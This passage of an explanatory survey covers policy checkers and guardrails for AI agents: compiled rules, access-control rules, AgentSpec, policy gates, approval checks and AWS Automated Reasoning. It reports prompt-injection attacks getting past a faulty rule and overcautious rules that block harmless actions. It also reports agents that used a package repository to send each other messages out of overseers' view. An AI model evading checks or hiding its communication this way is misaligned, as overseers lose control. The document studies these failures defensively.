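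These totals overstate the loss, because 42 of the airline candidates and 45 of the shop candidates were duplicates. The compiler rejected only 27 airline candidates and 3 shop candidates. Of the 27 airline rejections, 11 covered every action without naming any, 8 depended on information that the action does not include, 5 set conditions that nothing in the system could meet, and 3 appeared in too few of the five readings.

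Rejecting such rules is better than keeping them. In a separate test without these safeguards, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. One shop rule blocked every action, including the two searches that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer.

A faulty rule can also fail silently. In AgentDojo's chat tasks, one rule looked for a field called "recipient" that the messaging tools don't have, so it never stopped anything, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. Changing the rule to check other fields stopped all the attacks but cut success on ordinary tasks from 57% to 14%.

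As in the earlier railway-crossing example, the phrasing of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. If the record shows neither a confirmation nor an objection, "The agent may cancel only if the customer has confirmed" blocks a cancellation, while "The agent may not cancel if the customer has objected" allows it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the first form for any action that needs approval.

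The more serious problem is that some clauses never produce a working rule. The compiler found candidates in only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the shop's 12. The compiled rules still cut the share of the shop agent's changes to orders and accounts that broke the policy from 30.8% to 6.9%. But 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two clauses with no rule, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for the same item.

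The researchers nearly missed these violations because the separate hand-written rules they used to measure the results did not at first cover the two clauses properly either. The remaining violation rate appeared to be 3.3% until an audit with another language model exposed the problem. Any rate measured this way leaves out violations of clauses that the rules don't cover, so the true rate could be higher still.

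Some faulty rules look correct until someone tests them on past work. One clause in a telecom company's policy required the agent to confirm that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The compiler turned it into a rule that forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue. When Yu and colleagues replayed the rule over old runs in which the agent had succeeded, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Any company that has kept its agents' records can easily run the same test.

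### Access requirements without a rule

The losses were much larger when Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked a Claude model to turn 372 written requirements into executable access rules. Each requirement stated whether certain users may take an action on a resource, such as whether nurses may change prescriptions.

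| Method | Requirements that got past the first step | Requirements with a rule that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 77 (21%) | 57 (15%) |
| Step-by-step process with tests and repairs | 206 (55%) | 187 (50%) |

The better method therefore rejected 166 requirements outright. These requirements differ from missing list entries because the company has written down its decision, but the checker has nothing to apply. People lose access that the policy gives them if the checker refuses by default, and the policy's prohibitions have no effect if it permits by default.

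The 50% figure may be too high. The process generated its own test cases, so a misunderstanding could affect both a rule and its tests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing the tests does not prove that a rule has the intended meaning.

Rules that run without errors can still allow too much. Of the eight prohibitions that both methods attempted, the single prompt produced working rules for three and the longer process for seven. The single prompt also omitted the ownership condition from three of five rules about people's "own" records, which would give other people access to those records. A rule file that sets no default can also allow too much. When no rule applies, the policy language returns "undefined", and software that treats only "false" as a refusal will grant access.

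### Rules that stop at their examples

Language models can also write rules from examples of what goes wrong. In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed a language for rules that check an agent's actions and stop it or ask the user. They showed o1, then OpenAI's leading model, a tenth of the risky cases in two benchmarks and had it write rules for coding agents and household robots. The rules caught 87% of the 675 coding cases the model had not seen.

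The result for robots is usually given as 96%, but it is unclear what this measures. One table reports it as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which matches 215 of the 225 unseen cases. The abstract reports it as precision, the share of stopped actions that were risky, and reports that the rules caught 71% of risky actions.

Some misses were ordinary gaps in a deny-list. After seeing examples of agents deleting important configuration files, the model could write a rule that covered only the files and folders in those examples. Other rules were too broad. One about spilling liquids banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

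Human-written rules for the coding agent also raised false alarms. They flagged 333 programs, including 58 harmless ones that reviewers allowed to run. All 58 came from four of the 25 risk categories, in which every flag was a false alarm. A company could find such rules quickly by counting how often its reviewers overrule each one.

Defining rules more clearly can reduce both missed violations and interruptions of harmless actions. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports a test in which models judged synthetic tool calls against 23 rules. Beno's company makes a product that applies such rules. With only a one-sentence definition of each rule, the model Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of violations and interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions. With examples of what each rule does and does not cover, it caught 98.2% and interrupted 12. All 23 models caught more violations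 with the examples, and nearly all interrupted fewer harmless actions.

The original 77 interruptions also show how false alarms add up across a long list of rules. Each rule wrongly flagged only 2.5% of the actions it should have ignored, but every action was checked against all 23 rules, so 31% of harmless actions triggered at least one.

The strongest models did about as well when Beno replaced the names of commands and files in the examples with general descriptions. They could therefore apply a rule to commands the rule doesn't name, which a fixed list of names cannot do. But language models wrote both the test cases and the labels, so results on real agents' work could be worse.

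### Actions that need an approval on record

Security teams face the same problem when the missing record is an approval. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security team. The models drafted response plans using a catalogue of five actions: collecting evidence, isolating a computer, resetting administrators' passwords, blocking a network address and restoring a computer.

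If a plan contains an action outside the catalogue, the program logs it and drops it before applying the policy. None of the 800 plans contained such an action. However, the models were given the catalogue and had to answer in a fixed format, so the result is weak evidence about agents with more freedom. Dropping an unlisted action also refuses it by default, which would be a mistake if an incident needed a sixth kind of response.

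Restoring or isolating a computer requires approval. The checker removed 431 restorations and 35 isolations because the incident records contained no approval for them. None of these were steps that the human analysts had taken. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that private information outside the released records could have made some of the actions acceptable. The checker in effect applies the closed-world assumption to approvals.

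The analysts' own plans had no violations, partly because the researchers used rules to translate the analysts' logged tasks into the five actions, and those rules added the approval for isolating a computer. The researchers did not add this approval to the models' plans, so the study cannot show that people obtained approval more reliably than the models would have.

A missing approval is one of the easier gaps to escalate because someone with authority can give it. When Barbieri and colleagues held the 466 actions for approval instead of deleting them, the plans kept all the steps they shared with the analysts' plans but also kept more actions that the analysts had not taken. Someone would have to review these, which is worthwhile under the cost rule given earlier only if reviews cost little enough.

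Plans still needed checking even when the policy was in the model's instructions. Including the policy reduced the share of GPT-5.2's plans with a violation from 54% to 47%, but raised Claude's share from 36% to 87%.

The catalogue also includes blocking a network address, an action that no rule covers. The models proposed it 90 times when the analysts had not, and the checker passed it every time. The program recognised the action because it was in the catalogue, but nobody had decided when it was appropriate.

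### A commercial check with several results

Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, sells a service that checks chatbot answers and reports more than a pass or a fail. According to its guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and the service extracts logical rules and a list of variables. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the answer into those variables, and a logic program compares it with the rules.

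The service only reports its findings. The customer has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. The last column below gives reasonable choices for each outcome.

| Outcome | What it means | What the customer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the part of the answer that the service translated | Show the answer, after considering what the variables leave out |
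| Invalid | The answer contradicts the rules | Rewrite it using the feedback, or withhold it |
| Undetermined because of missing conditions | The answer is consistent with the rules but does not address all that apply | Ask the user for the missing facts, or state the conditions |
| Undetermined because the check failed | The translation is ambiguous, or the logic is too complex | Rephrase and try again, or escalate |
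| Outside the policy's vocabulary | No variable captures the statement, so the service does not check it | Use another check, or decide whether to show it unchecked |

The service may call a statement valid even when the policy can't represent part of it. In an example from the guide, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the service may call the statement valid, and a customer who automatically shows every valid answer would show this one.

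The logical proof also covers only the translated version of the answer. If the language model mistranslates either the document or the answer, the verdict can be wrong even though the proof is correct. The vendor's service automatically scores each new policy for coverage and accuracy, but these scores measure how well the extracted rules represent the document, not how often the final verdicts are right. The guide gives no error rate from customers' use, so customers need to test the service on answers they have checked themselves.

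AWS suggests saving results for repeated questions to reduce costs. Each saved result should carry the version of the policy that produced it.

### Sanctions lists, drug databases and package registries

Compliance databases that predate AI agents have the same gaps. The 69% detection rate in Huyut's sanctions test is also a benchmark result, because the bank customers were invented. A rate for real customers would be harder to measure, since banks seldom learn which sanctioned people their screening missed.

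A drug-interaction database is in effect a deny-list of pairs of medicines. If an AI system finds no entry for a pair, the pair may be safe or nobody may have studied it. A separate list of the pairs that researchers have tested and found safe would distinguish these cases.

Software-package registries look more like allow-lists, but a tool's presence in an open registry does not mean that anyone has approved it. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, note that a malicious tool can keep a harmless description. Even a company-approved registry can be misused. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* discusses a real incident in which OpenAI agents used a package repository, meant for downloading software, to send messages to one another. An allow-list of destinations would have let every message through, because the repository was on it. A rule that allowed agents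 to download from the repository but not upload to it could have caught the messages.
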